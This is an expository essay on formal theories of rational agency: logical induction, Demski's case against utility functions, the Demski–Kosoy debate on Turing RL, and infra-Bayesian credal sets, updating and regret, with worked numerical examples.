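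A defender of conditionalization can add the missing hypothesis. Laplace's rule works for a coin of any fixed bias, but it fails if the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times and so on, because the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 5/6. We could then add hypotheses about runs. Demski isn't sure who would win if critics kept finding counterexamples and defenders kept adding hypotheses.

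### Logical induction

Logical induction defines good reasoning in terms of a bookie who takes risks. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) for uncertainty about mathematics, where the classical Dutch book test is too strict. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, anyone less than certain of it will lose to a bookie who has calculated the digit.

The set-up has three parts:

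- A theorem prover slowly adds sentences to a list of proven ones.
- A market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. A ticket on a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, so the prices serve as the agent's probabilities.
- Traders look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. The time a trader needs to work out its strategy for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, which is what computer scientists mean by polynomial time.

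Each day, we calculate the total value of a trader's cash and tickets under every way of calling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the prover reaches the sentence on day 10. The trader's loss never exceeds $5. After a thousand days it has spent $500 on tickets worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing.

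A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two such sentences is true. A trader who buys ten tickets on the first at 20 cents each and ten on the second at 30 cents each spends $5 on tickets that together must be worth at least $10.

| | Classical Dutch book | Exploitation of a logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Bookie's knowledge | any logical fact | what a polynomial-time strategy can use |
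| Bookie's risk | none | a loss up to some fixed limit |
| Agent's failure | any sure loss, however small | losses that grow without limit |

A logical inductor can therefore lose a million dollars to a trader and still meet the criterion, as long as the losses stop growing. It can also lose without limit to a bookie with much more computing power. Its prices on any one day may violate the probability axioms, so logical induction relaxes even the coherence requirement that Jeffrey kept.

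### How the market finds its prices

The market must set prices that account for trades that depend on those prices. Suppose one trader wants 2 × (0.8 − p) tickets on a sentence at price p, and another wants 3 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel when p is 0.56, so the market sets the price at $0.56. If the traders wanted to buy at every price, the market would set the price at $1, where buying can't be profitable.

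This works only if a small change in price never causes a sudden jump in a trader's orders. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above, no price balances the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that balancing prices exist.

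Their algorithm holds each trader to a budget and combines an infinite list of traders into a single firm, which exploits the market if any polynomial-time trader does. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's trades can't make a profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. It finds these prices only approximately, but it keeps the errors so small that the firm's total gains never exceed $1.

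One answer to Carnap's question about where new probabilities come from is that they are the prices that balance the traders, and traders who predict badly run out of money. Demski notes that we could describe any day's change as virtual evidence, but only after calculating the new prices. There may be several sets of balancing prices, and the criterion gives no reason to choose one over another.

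### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. They derive the inductor's other properties by describing traders that would get rich if it lacked them.

- Its price for each sentence converges. The trader who buys low and sells high would otherwise profit from every swing.
- In the limit its prices obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.
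- It learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for a given input is to run it, which takes longer for each new input. The inductor learns to be nearly certain of the nth case by day n, perhaps long before the run finishes.
- It is well calibrated. If the sentences it prices at 80 cents turned out true 90% of the time, a trader could buy them all and make 10 cents a ticket on average. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.
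- It never becomes certain of a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

These results hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. An inductor's prices could be absurd for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

A logical inductor also comes to satisfy the martingale condition approximately, and a version of reflection. Roughly, it learns to give a sentence a probability of at least 95% conditional on later being more than 95% confident in it, even if its current probability for the sentence is low.

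The exact reflection principle fails, and the inductor is right to violate it. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if the inductor's probability for it next year is below 0.5. If the inductor learns that next year's probability will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so it should assign a probability of 0 rather than 0.5. If it learns only that next year's probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell whether that probability will be below 0.5, so it assigns roughly 0.5. The principle can fail even when nothing impairs the inductor's later judgment, because knowing its future probability exactly sometimes gives it information it won't have then.

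Demski points out that the inductor trusts its future prices as its program defines them, but not whatever its computer displays tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the calculation. It needn't trust another logical inductor either, even one that has run for much longer. Demski says that two inductors come to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback, but this claim relies on an unpublished theorem. He sees no reason for them ever to agree on sentences that the theory can't decide.

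### Utility as a logically uncertain variable

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses this machinery to replace the utility function. The agent takes as its utility a logically uncertain variable U, with values between fixed limits. Such a variable is a number that a formula defines uniquely, even if nobody can calculate it, such as the output of a very long computation. The agent can revise its expectation of U in any way that traders can't exploit.

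The agent can estimate its expectation of U from the market's prices. Suppose U lies between 0 and 1, and "U is above 0", "U is above 0.25", "U is above 0.5" and "U is above 0.75" cost 90, 70, 40 and 20 cents. The average price, 0.55, approximates the expected value of U, and using more thresholds makes the estimate more precise. To choose between actions, the agent compares its expectation of U given each one, without ever having to evaluate U on a complete world.

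This also gives the agent something to act on when it faces Kosoy's halting program. The chance that her button ever goes down is Ω, which no program can compute, but the agent can treat Ω as a logically uncertain variable, with a computable expectation each day. But that expectation stays above Ω even in the limit, because the inductor never rules out that some programs that in fact run for ever will halt. The theory can prove ever better lower bounds for Ω, but beyond a certain point it can't prove better upper bounds.

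The function on worlds also remains in a limited sense. In the limit, the prices define a probability distribution over all consistent completions of the theory, and U has a value in each of them. Demski accepts that the approach is compatible with a "true" utility function in this sense, but he thinks that deliberation comes first and the function is only what it converges to. The completed theories are also nothing like physical configurations of the universe.

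He thinks human values work in a similar way. After sleeping on a decision, you may have a firmer view without being able to name anything you learned. If values are the endpoint of such reflection, a program that keeps revising its answers could approach them without ever knowing that it had reached them. Kosoy finds it fairly easy to imagine that she has a fixed utility function, apart from some inconsistency in how she discounts the future. She suggests that philosophical deliberation about values may be partly a show people put on for strategic reasons.

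### How a coherent agent can put something off for ever

An agent that wants only to press the button at some point should press it eventually, according to an argument Demski sketches. Suppose it never does:

1. The agent learns that if it presses today, it is almost certain to have pressed at some point.
2. To prefer waiting every day, it must become at least as confident of an eventual press if it waits.
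3. But the theory can't rule out that it will never press, so the probability of "never" stays above some positive number. Waiting must eventually look worse than pressing.

Kosoy asked for a rigorous theorem, and Demski hasn't given one.

If waiting has some other benefit, the agent may wait for ever. Suppose pressing is worth 10, never pressing is worth −10, and pressing after a certain program has halted is worth 15. The program actually runs for ever, but the theory can't prove this. Suppose the agent's probabilities for what happens if it waits settle as follows:

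| What happens if the agent waits | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| the program halts, and the agent then presses | 0.30 | 15 |
| the program never halts, and the agent eventually gives up and presses | 0.69 | 10 |
| the agent never presses | 0.01 | −10 |

Waiting is worth 4.5 + 6.9 − 0.1 = 11.3, and pressing now is worth 10. The agent makes the same comparison every day and ends up with −10, although it is always 99% confident that it will press.

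It does learn from the delay. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns not to expect programs that run forever to halt within any computable time limit. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain that it won't press within the next n days, or even the next 2^n days, while remaining 99% sure that it will press eventually. Bolker's continuity axiom rules out this combination, so replacing the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms with logical induction means giving up continuity as well as exact coherence.

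The beliefs count as coherent because no trader can make unlimited profit from them at bounded risk. A trader who thinks the agent will never press can sell tickets on "it will press" for 99 cents each. But on any day the agent might still press later, and the trader would then owe $1 on every ticket. Each sale adds to the trader's possible loss, and its profit never becomes certain. Demski compares the agent's confidence to a belief in non-standard numbers, which come after all the ordinary ones and which the axioms of arithmetic can't rule out.

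He grants that we might strongly object if a system we built behaved like this. In a later discussion with Kosoy, he thought it would be hard for an agent to always have something better to do, and that it might be possible to prove that the agent eventually presses here too. The hope that a program will halt could be one such lasting reason to wait, if an inductor's prices can settle as in the table, but the theorems above don't establish that they can.

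The rule for choosing also has a gap. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, and that they don't know whether logical inductors have good beliefs about logically impossible suppositions. An agent whose program determines its choice needs such beliefs. If it will wait today, then "I press today" contradicts a fact about its program, and its expectation of U given a press may be badly wrong.

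In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy argues more broadly that a complete theory would have to say what language the agent's propositions are in and how observations change the propositions' desirability, and then prove that the agent behaves well as a result. She takes Demski to believe that logical induction can do all this, but thinks he hasn't shown it.

### Is Turing RL enough?

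Kosoy thinks her own approach can already accommodate what is right in radical probabilism. In Turing reinforcement learning, or Turing RL, the agent has a computer as well as an environment. It can run programs and learn from their output as it does from other observations, and it has joint uncertainty about the results and the world. So its beliefs about the physical world will sometimes change without any physical evidence, as Jeffrey allows. Kosoy says that in these cases the agent has updated on secret evidence from mathematics.

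Demski replies that Turing RL deals with logical uncertainty, a major reason for interest in radical probabilism, but not with radical probabilism itself. A Turing RL agent still follows a fixed rule for updating, and he denies that rationality requires one. He agrees that we can picture free updates as responses to hidden evidence, but he prefers a theory that, like logical induction, defines which changes of belief are rational without describing what happens inside the agent. An agent that conditionalizes on hidden evidence also isn't guaranteed to converge or be calibrated, as the fair coin example shows.

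Kosoy then asks why it matters that a trader could exploit an agent if nobody in its environment can make the trades. She thinks standards for belief should come from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski concedes that this is a weakness, but replies that arguments from exploitation keep yielding properties that seem desirable for other reasons. He would like a formal link to practical success. Kosoy's question is pressing because the agent that waits for ever satisfies the logical inductor's standard and still gets the worst result available.

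Demski and Kosoy are closer to agreement on whether Turing RL could imitate a radical probabilist. The agent would run a program that works out what the radical probabilist would think, and learn whether to trust the output. Demski raises this possibility but warns that simulating a reasoner may take far more computation than being one. Kosoy is fairly sure the imitation is possible. She admits that an agent whose hypotheses were all opaque programs of this kind would learn slowly and need a lot of computation, and suggests using such programs only as parts of more transparent hypotheses.

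Kosoy says she would accept a theory that kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of utility function. Demski agrees that logical induction isn't that theory, but suspects that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. In a logical inductor's market, each sentence has a single price. Demski suggests letting the agent's buying and selling prices for a ticket differ, which would bring the market closer to infra-Bayesian beliefs, though he doesn't know what formalism could unify the two theories.

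## What does infra-Bayesianism drop, and what does it keep?

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor. They set out the theory in their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An agent's belief can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, but the agent still has an ordinary utility function.

### When the truth isn't among the hypotheses

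A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete account of how its environment behaves, and gives each one a prior probability. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is on the list. If the true environment has any positive prior probability, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions will come to match what happens. The learner may still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

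*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows what can go wrong without realizability. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. By Laplace's rule, after h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, this estimate approaches 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best any fixed bias can do. But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads 4 times, tails 8 times, and so on.

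| Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads next | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it keeps favouring that side for longer each time. It favours heads for the first 11 tails in a run of 32, and later for the first 43 in a run of 128.

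A Bayesian could again add a hypothesis about runs. Kosoy thinks this can't work in general, because an agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so they must all be simpler than the agent. The world contains the agent, and may contain others just as complex, so none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Two agents trying to predict each other also can't usually both succeed. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that Bayesians have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, which is false even though they give it a probability of 1.

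A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that a learner always needs to be able to compute its hypotheses. In the commenter's example, an unknown function takes a network of points and lines and gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose its own test can tell which function it is by asking about a network of ten points, all joined, for which the first gives 10 and the second gives 1. A reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It is much less plausible that we could write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and also includes an exact description of the universe.

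### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to cover only part of the world. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits may follow a pattern that no program can compute. Her hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to the even-numbered bits being 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits.

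If a Bayesian takes some average of the distributions in this set, the result is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, and those predictions can make its other predictions worse. Suppose a Bayesian has two hypotheses. On the first, the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered ones are fair coin flips. On the second, every bit is 0 with probability 0.9. If 85% of the odd-numbered bits turn out to be 0, each pair of bits favours the second hypothesis by a factor of about 1.17 on average, which compounds to about four million after a hundred pairs. The Bayesian now gives each even-numbered bit a 10% chance of being 1, even though every one so far has been 0.

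Kosoy's sets are called credal sets, an idea she took from the older field of imprecise probability. A credal set is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every average of its members. If there are only two possibilities, it is an interval. For an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1. If we learn that at most a quarter of the balls are red, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.25. When an agent assigns no exact probabilities, its uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

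The agent then chooses by maximin expected utility. It calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This is less cautious than judging each option by its worst possible outcome. A bet that wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 is treated as one that wins with probability 0.3, rather than as a certain loss. Adding averages of the distributions to the set never changes the choice, because an average of several expected utilities can't be lower than the lowest of them.

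An infra-Bayesian also has a prior, with a probability for each of its partial hypotheses. To value a plan, it finds the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages the results, weighted by the prior. If each hypothesis contains a single distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

### Omega's two questions

Gelb illustrates the advantage of credal sets with a game. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions, A or B, to ask a player. The four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

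Bob is a Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance on either question. He expects 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 a round, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict his bets. If Bob would bet yes on both questions, Omega can do this:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes | no | B | −$1 |
| no | yes | A | −$1 |
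| no | no | either | −$1 |

Bob loses three times out of four, and his average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

Suspecting that Omega is biased doesn't help him, as long as he thinks its choice of question is unrelated to his bets. Once Omega asks him A, he must give either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 0.5, so one of the two bets looks worth at least 5 cents. He will therefore bet, whatever single distribution he has over the answers and Omega's choice.

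Gelb's infra-Bayesian player, Ingrid, has a credal set containing every distribution in which the four pairs of answers are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega's choice depends on them. For any plan to bet on both questions, some distribution in the set gives her −$0.475. If she plans to bet on only one, Omega can ask that question exactly when she would get it wrong, which gives her −$0.50. Refusing is worth $0 under every distribution, so she refuses.

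Either player could do better by tossing a fair coin after hearing the question and letting it decide the bet, if Omega couldn't predict the toss. The bet would then win half the time whichever question Omega asked, for an average gain of $0.05. But Appel and Kosoy don't assume that an agent has a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can read or influence.

### Can a Bayesian escape?

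A Bayesian like Bob can also refuse to bet if he believes that Omega asks whichever question he would get wrong. He then values betting at −$0.475, as Ingrid does. Gelb accepts this but says it gives the world an odd causal structure. Once Omega has asked him question A, Bob has to think that the answer is probably no if he bets yes and probably yes if he bets no, even though his bet can't change the answer.

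How odd this is depends on one's decision theory. An evidential decision theorist can treat the bet as evidence about the answer, and so refuse to bet. A causal decision theorist compares the two bets with the answer held fixed, and bets because one of them still looks worth at least 5 cents.

Bob also doesn't need an exact model of Omega. He could include the simple hypothesis that he loses three quarters of his bets in this game, and a few dozen rounds would confirm it. The game therefore counts only against Bayesians who lack such a hypothesis. The more general difficulty is that nobody can list in advance all the rough hypotheses they might need.

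Gelb calls the game a Dutch book, but Bob wins a quarter of the rounds, so his loss is certain only over many rounds. Omega also knows the answers and Bob doesn't. By the standard Demski applied to Lewis and Teller's bookie, losing to someone better informed isn't a sign of irrationality. Kosoy judges beliefs by how well they help an agent achieve its goals, so for her the loss counts against Bob's beliefs even though Omega knows more.

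### Which part of independence goes

Maximin expected utility has its own representation theorem, which shows where the rule departs from expected utility maximization. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with an objection that Daniel Ellsberg raised against Savage in 1961. Urn 1 contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn 2 contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on urn 1 than urn 2, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability distribution fits these choices, because red and black would each need a probability below 0.5 in urn 2, and the two probabilities must sum to 1.

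Gilboa and Schmeidler's options are acts, as in Savage's theory, except that the outcome in each state is a lottery with known probabilities. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. To mix two acts, we toss a coin, possibly a biased one, to decide which act's prize the agent receives. The version published in 1989 has six axioms:

- Weak order: preferences are complete and transitive.
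- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for every constant act h.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
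- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

The first five axioms hold if and only if, for some utility function u and some closed convex set C of distributions, the agent ranks acts by the lowest expected value of u across the distributions in C. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Adding the sixth axiom makes C unique too.

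The standard independence axiom is certainty-independence without the requirement that the option mixed in be constant. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of black in urn 2 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. A bet on black is then worth 0.3 in the worst case, and so is a bet on red. Now toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets. Whatever colour is drawn, the chance of winning is 0.5, so the mixture is worth 0.5. Since the two bets are equally good, full independence requires mixing a bet on black with a bet on red to be as good as mixing a bet on red with itself, which is worth only 0.3.

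The two bets hedge each other, since one wins when the other loses. A constant act provides no hedge, so mixing every option half and half with a sure utility of c turns a lowest expected utility of m into 0.5m + 0.5c and leaves the ranking unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that standard independence fails to account for hedging between options, and under their uncertainty aversion axiom the agent welcomes it. Ingrid values the unpredictable coin in Omega's game for the same reason.

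### What happens to the utility function

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the utility function unchanged. Certainty-independence is the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for constant acts, and Gilboa and Schmeidler get u directly from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Their agent maximises expected utility when the probabilities are known. Allais's gambles have known probabilities, so the agent can't make both of the choices he describes.

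Like Savage's theorem, this theorem requires preferences over far-fetched acts, because the agent must rank every assignment of lotteries to states that uses only finitely many lotteries. These preferences determine both the utility function and the credal set.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore keeps the part of the standard theory that Demski rejects. Its utility function gives a number to each complete history of an agent's actions and observations, so it still assigns values to whole worlds, though not to physical configurations of particles. The basic theory also requires the function to be continuous and bounded (between 0 and 1, say), which excludes the button preference.

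### Remembering what didn't happen

If an agent updates a credal set in the obvious way, by conditionalizing each distribution in it separately, the agent may abandon a plan that it had good reason to make.

For example, suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, and the other pays 1 if it is red or yellow. The first wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions. The second's probability of winning could be as low as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls, so the agent chooses the first.

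Someone now draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. If the agent conditionalizes each distribution, the probability of black ranges from 0 (no black balls) to 2/3 (60 black balls), and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The agent's bet now wins only if the ball is black, so its lowest value is 0, while the rejected bet's is 1/3. The agent would pay to switch. But both bets would have paid the same if the ball had been yellow, so learning that it isn't yellow gives the agent no reason to switch.

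The original choice made sense because a bet on "black or yellow" has the same chance of winning whatever the urn's composition, since fewer black balls means more yellow ones. Once the agent conditionalizes, it no longer takes into account that yellow balls would have made up for a shortage of black ones.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps a record of it. The belief is a set of pairs called a-measures, written (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant, neither of which may be negative. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a compact version of the definitions. A pair assigns an option with utility f the value

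λE_μ[f] + b

where E_μ[f] is the expected value of f under μ. The value of the option is the lowest figure that any pair in the set gives it. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs that meets some technical conditions and has a fixed scale, so that a sure utility of 0 is worth 0 and a sure utility of 1 is worth 1. An ordinary credal set is the case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

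When the agent learns that an event L is true, each pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here L also stands for the function that is 1 where the event is true and 0 where it is false. μL is the part of μ inside L, without rescaling. The function g gives the utility the agent would have received if L had been false, and λμ((1 − L)g) is the contribution of those cases to expected utility, which the agent adds to b. Finally, the agent subtracts the same constant from every b and multiplies every pair by the same factor, so that sure utilities of 0 and 1 are again worth 0 and 1.

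In the urn example, L is "not yellow", and g is 1 because both bets pay if the ball is yellow. The offset b is therefore the prior probability of yellow.

| Black balls | Yellow balls | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset b | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

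The lowest values are 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps its bet. The final rescaling changes nothing in this case.

With only one distribution, the offset would make no difference, because it would add the same amount to every option. The final step would subtract that amount and divide the rest by the probability of L, which is the same as conditionalizing. The offset matters here because it varies with the composition of the urn.

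### Why the update depends on values

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, study a similar urn and compare two choices. In both, the agent bets on one of the other two colours after learning that the ball is not yellow. The choices differ in whether a yellow ball would have paid 1, as above, or nothing.

If yellow pays nothing, a bet on red is worth 1/3 before the draw and a bet on black might be worth 0, so the agent plans to bet on red. If yellow pays 1, it plans to bet on black. The urn and the news are the same in both versions, so an update rule that depends only on the agent's beliefs and the news must lead to the same bet in both, which contradicts one of the two plans.

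Economists have proposed two such rules. Full Bayesian updating conditionalizes every distribution. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the news the highest probability. In the urn, that leaves only the composition with 60 black balls and no yellow ones. Heyen criticises maximum-likelihood updating for giving unintuitive results in other examples.

| Rule | Colour chosen if yellow pays nothing | Colour chosen if yellow pays 1 |
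|---|---|---|
| Plan made before the draw | red | black |
| Full Bayesian updating | red | red |
| Maximum-likelihood updating | black | black |
| Infra-Bayesian updating | red | black |

Only the infra-Bayesian update carries out both plans, because g differs between the two versions. Hanany and Klibanoff get the same result without offsets. They apply Bayes' rule to some of the distributions and discard the rest. Which ones they keep depends on the agent's preferences, the news and the available options. If yellow pays 1, for example, the agent could keep only the compositions with at least 30 black balls. The lowest probability would then be 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends this approach to other models, including ones based on regret.

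All these agents carry out their plans by giving up consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) describes an experiment that tested whether people satisfy consequentialism and also stick to their plans. The participants made choices before and after receiving a signal about an urn with balls of three colours. Most of those who were neutral towards unknown probabilities did both, while most of those who disliked unknown probabilities failed to do at least one.

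An infra-Bayesian's update may even depend on what the agent would have done. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments possible but assigns them no probabilities. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

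Suppose the coin lands heads. If we ignore what would have happened on tails, the two answers look equally good, since each is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But if the agent would have said "tails" on tails, the offset is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better worst case. If the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 and 0.25, while saying "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75, so the agent should say "heads".

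Beliefs and values are therefore much more closely connected than in Bayesian theory. Two Bayesians with the same prior and the same evidence end up with the same probabilities, whatever they want, but two infra-Bayesians may not. Even the weight of the evidence depends on values. When an infra-Bayesian updates its prior over hypotheses, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by a number that plays the role of the probability of the news. For a hypothesis that consists of the urn's credal set, this number is the value of getting 1 if the ball isn't yellow minus the value of getting 0 if it isn't, with the payoff for yellow, g, the same in both cases. If yellow pays nothing, the difference is 1/3, which is the lowest probability of "not yellow" in the set. If yellow pays 1, the difference is 1, which is the highest.

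We can read a credal set as a claim that the true distribution is somewhere in the set. It is harder to read a set of a-measures this way, because b counts utility from events that the agent knows didn't happen. An agent in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory can revise its probabilities without consulting its desires, but an infra-Bayesian generally can't update without its utility function. An agent whose values were changing would have to decide which values to use for g.

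An agent could avoid these complications by choosing a plan for every possible observation at the start and never updating. Kosoy says plain credal sets are enough for this. The a-measures let the agent follow the same plan while working out each step only when it gets there.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

If the questioner is really a quizmaster who picks questions at random, Ingrid still refuses Omega's bets and gives up 5 cents a round. Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst case. An agent that plans against Murphy may miss many good opportunities in a world without him.

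They reply that the maximin value is only a guaranteed minimum, and an agent will do better if nobody is working against it. This is true of many plans, such as a bet on urn 2, which will usually win more often than in the worst case. But this reply doesn't help Ingrid, because refusing always gives her exactly 0.

A better reply is that the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis. Suppose one of Ingrid's hypotheses is that the questions are random, and the other is that Omega may choose them however it likes. If she gives the first a weight of w, betting is worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w), which is positive when w is greater than about 0.905, so she bets above that threshold. A Bayesian who gives the remaining weight to an Omega that predicts his bets and tries to beat him has the same threshold.

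The agent's choices therefore depend heavily on which uncertainties it puts inside a hypothesis and which it handles with weights. Suppose a meteor might destroy the city tonight. Working is worth 0.9 if the city survives and 0 if it doesn't, while phoning your parents is worth 0.8 if the city survives and 0.01 if it doesn't. If you treat the meteor as a separate hypothesis with a weight of 1%, working is worth 0.891 and phoning about 0.792, so you work. If you include both possibilities in one hypothesis without probabilities, each option is worth only its worst case, which is 0 for working and 0.01 for phoning, so you phone, and you would do the same every night.

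If an agent weights possibilities by probability, a disaster it can't prevent doesn't affect its choices, because the disaster lowers the value of every option equally. But an infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst case in a credal set. If the set includes such a disaster, every option is equally bad, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore choose sensibly only if their hypotheses are specific enough to rule such disasters out.

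Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't determine how large the credal set should be. It derives the set from the agent's choices, so a wide set could mean that the agent knows little or is very cautious. Caution is clearly justified when an opponent gains whatever the agent loses, since maximin is then the standard rule for choosing a strategy. For other cases, Kosoy argues that exact probabilities for everything would be wrong anyway. That is a good reason to doubt a Bayesian's estimate of 5 cents a round, but it doesn't show that −47.5 cents is a better one. Whether the guaranteed minimum is worth having depends on how quickly the agent can learn that a more favourable hypothesis is true.

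## Can infra-Bayesian agents learn, and at what cost?

Suppose Ingrid plays Omega's game thousands of times and considers two hypotheses, one that the questions are random and the other that Omega may choose them however it likes. The best average she can guarantee is 5 cents a round under the first and $0 under the second. She has learned successfully if her average winnings approach the best guarantee under the true hypothesis.

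The usual name for the shortfall is regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define it for hypotheses that give each action a credal set of distributions over what the agent might observe. An action's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward over that set. If V is the highest guaranteed value of any action under the true hypothesis, then over T rounds:

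regret = T × V − expected total reward

An environment can fit several hypotheses at once. If the questions are random, both of Ingrid's hypotheses are true, because an Omega that is free to choose in any way could choose at random. A learner with low regret on every hypothesis must then earn nearly 5 cents a round. So the learner can exploit a friendly environment if one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment friendly.

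### What low regret leaves out

Aryal and colleagues give an example in which the agent has no such hypothesis. It chooses between two arms, like two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Nature can pick new probabilities every round. The second arm has the highest guaranteed expected payoff, 0.4 per round, so an agent that always plays it has no regret.

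Suppose the first arm's probability was actually 0.7 throughout and the second's was 0.4. The agent has then missed out on 0.3 of expected reward a round, or 300 over a thousand rounds. In most work on adversarial environments this would count as regret, because regret is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight.

With only two arms, the agent could satisfy both standards. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, keep regret in hindsight to the order of √T if they can randomise. The best arm in hindsight yields at least as much as the second arm, so these algorithms also achieve close to 0.4 or better.

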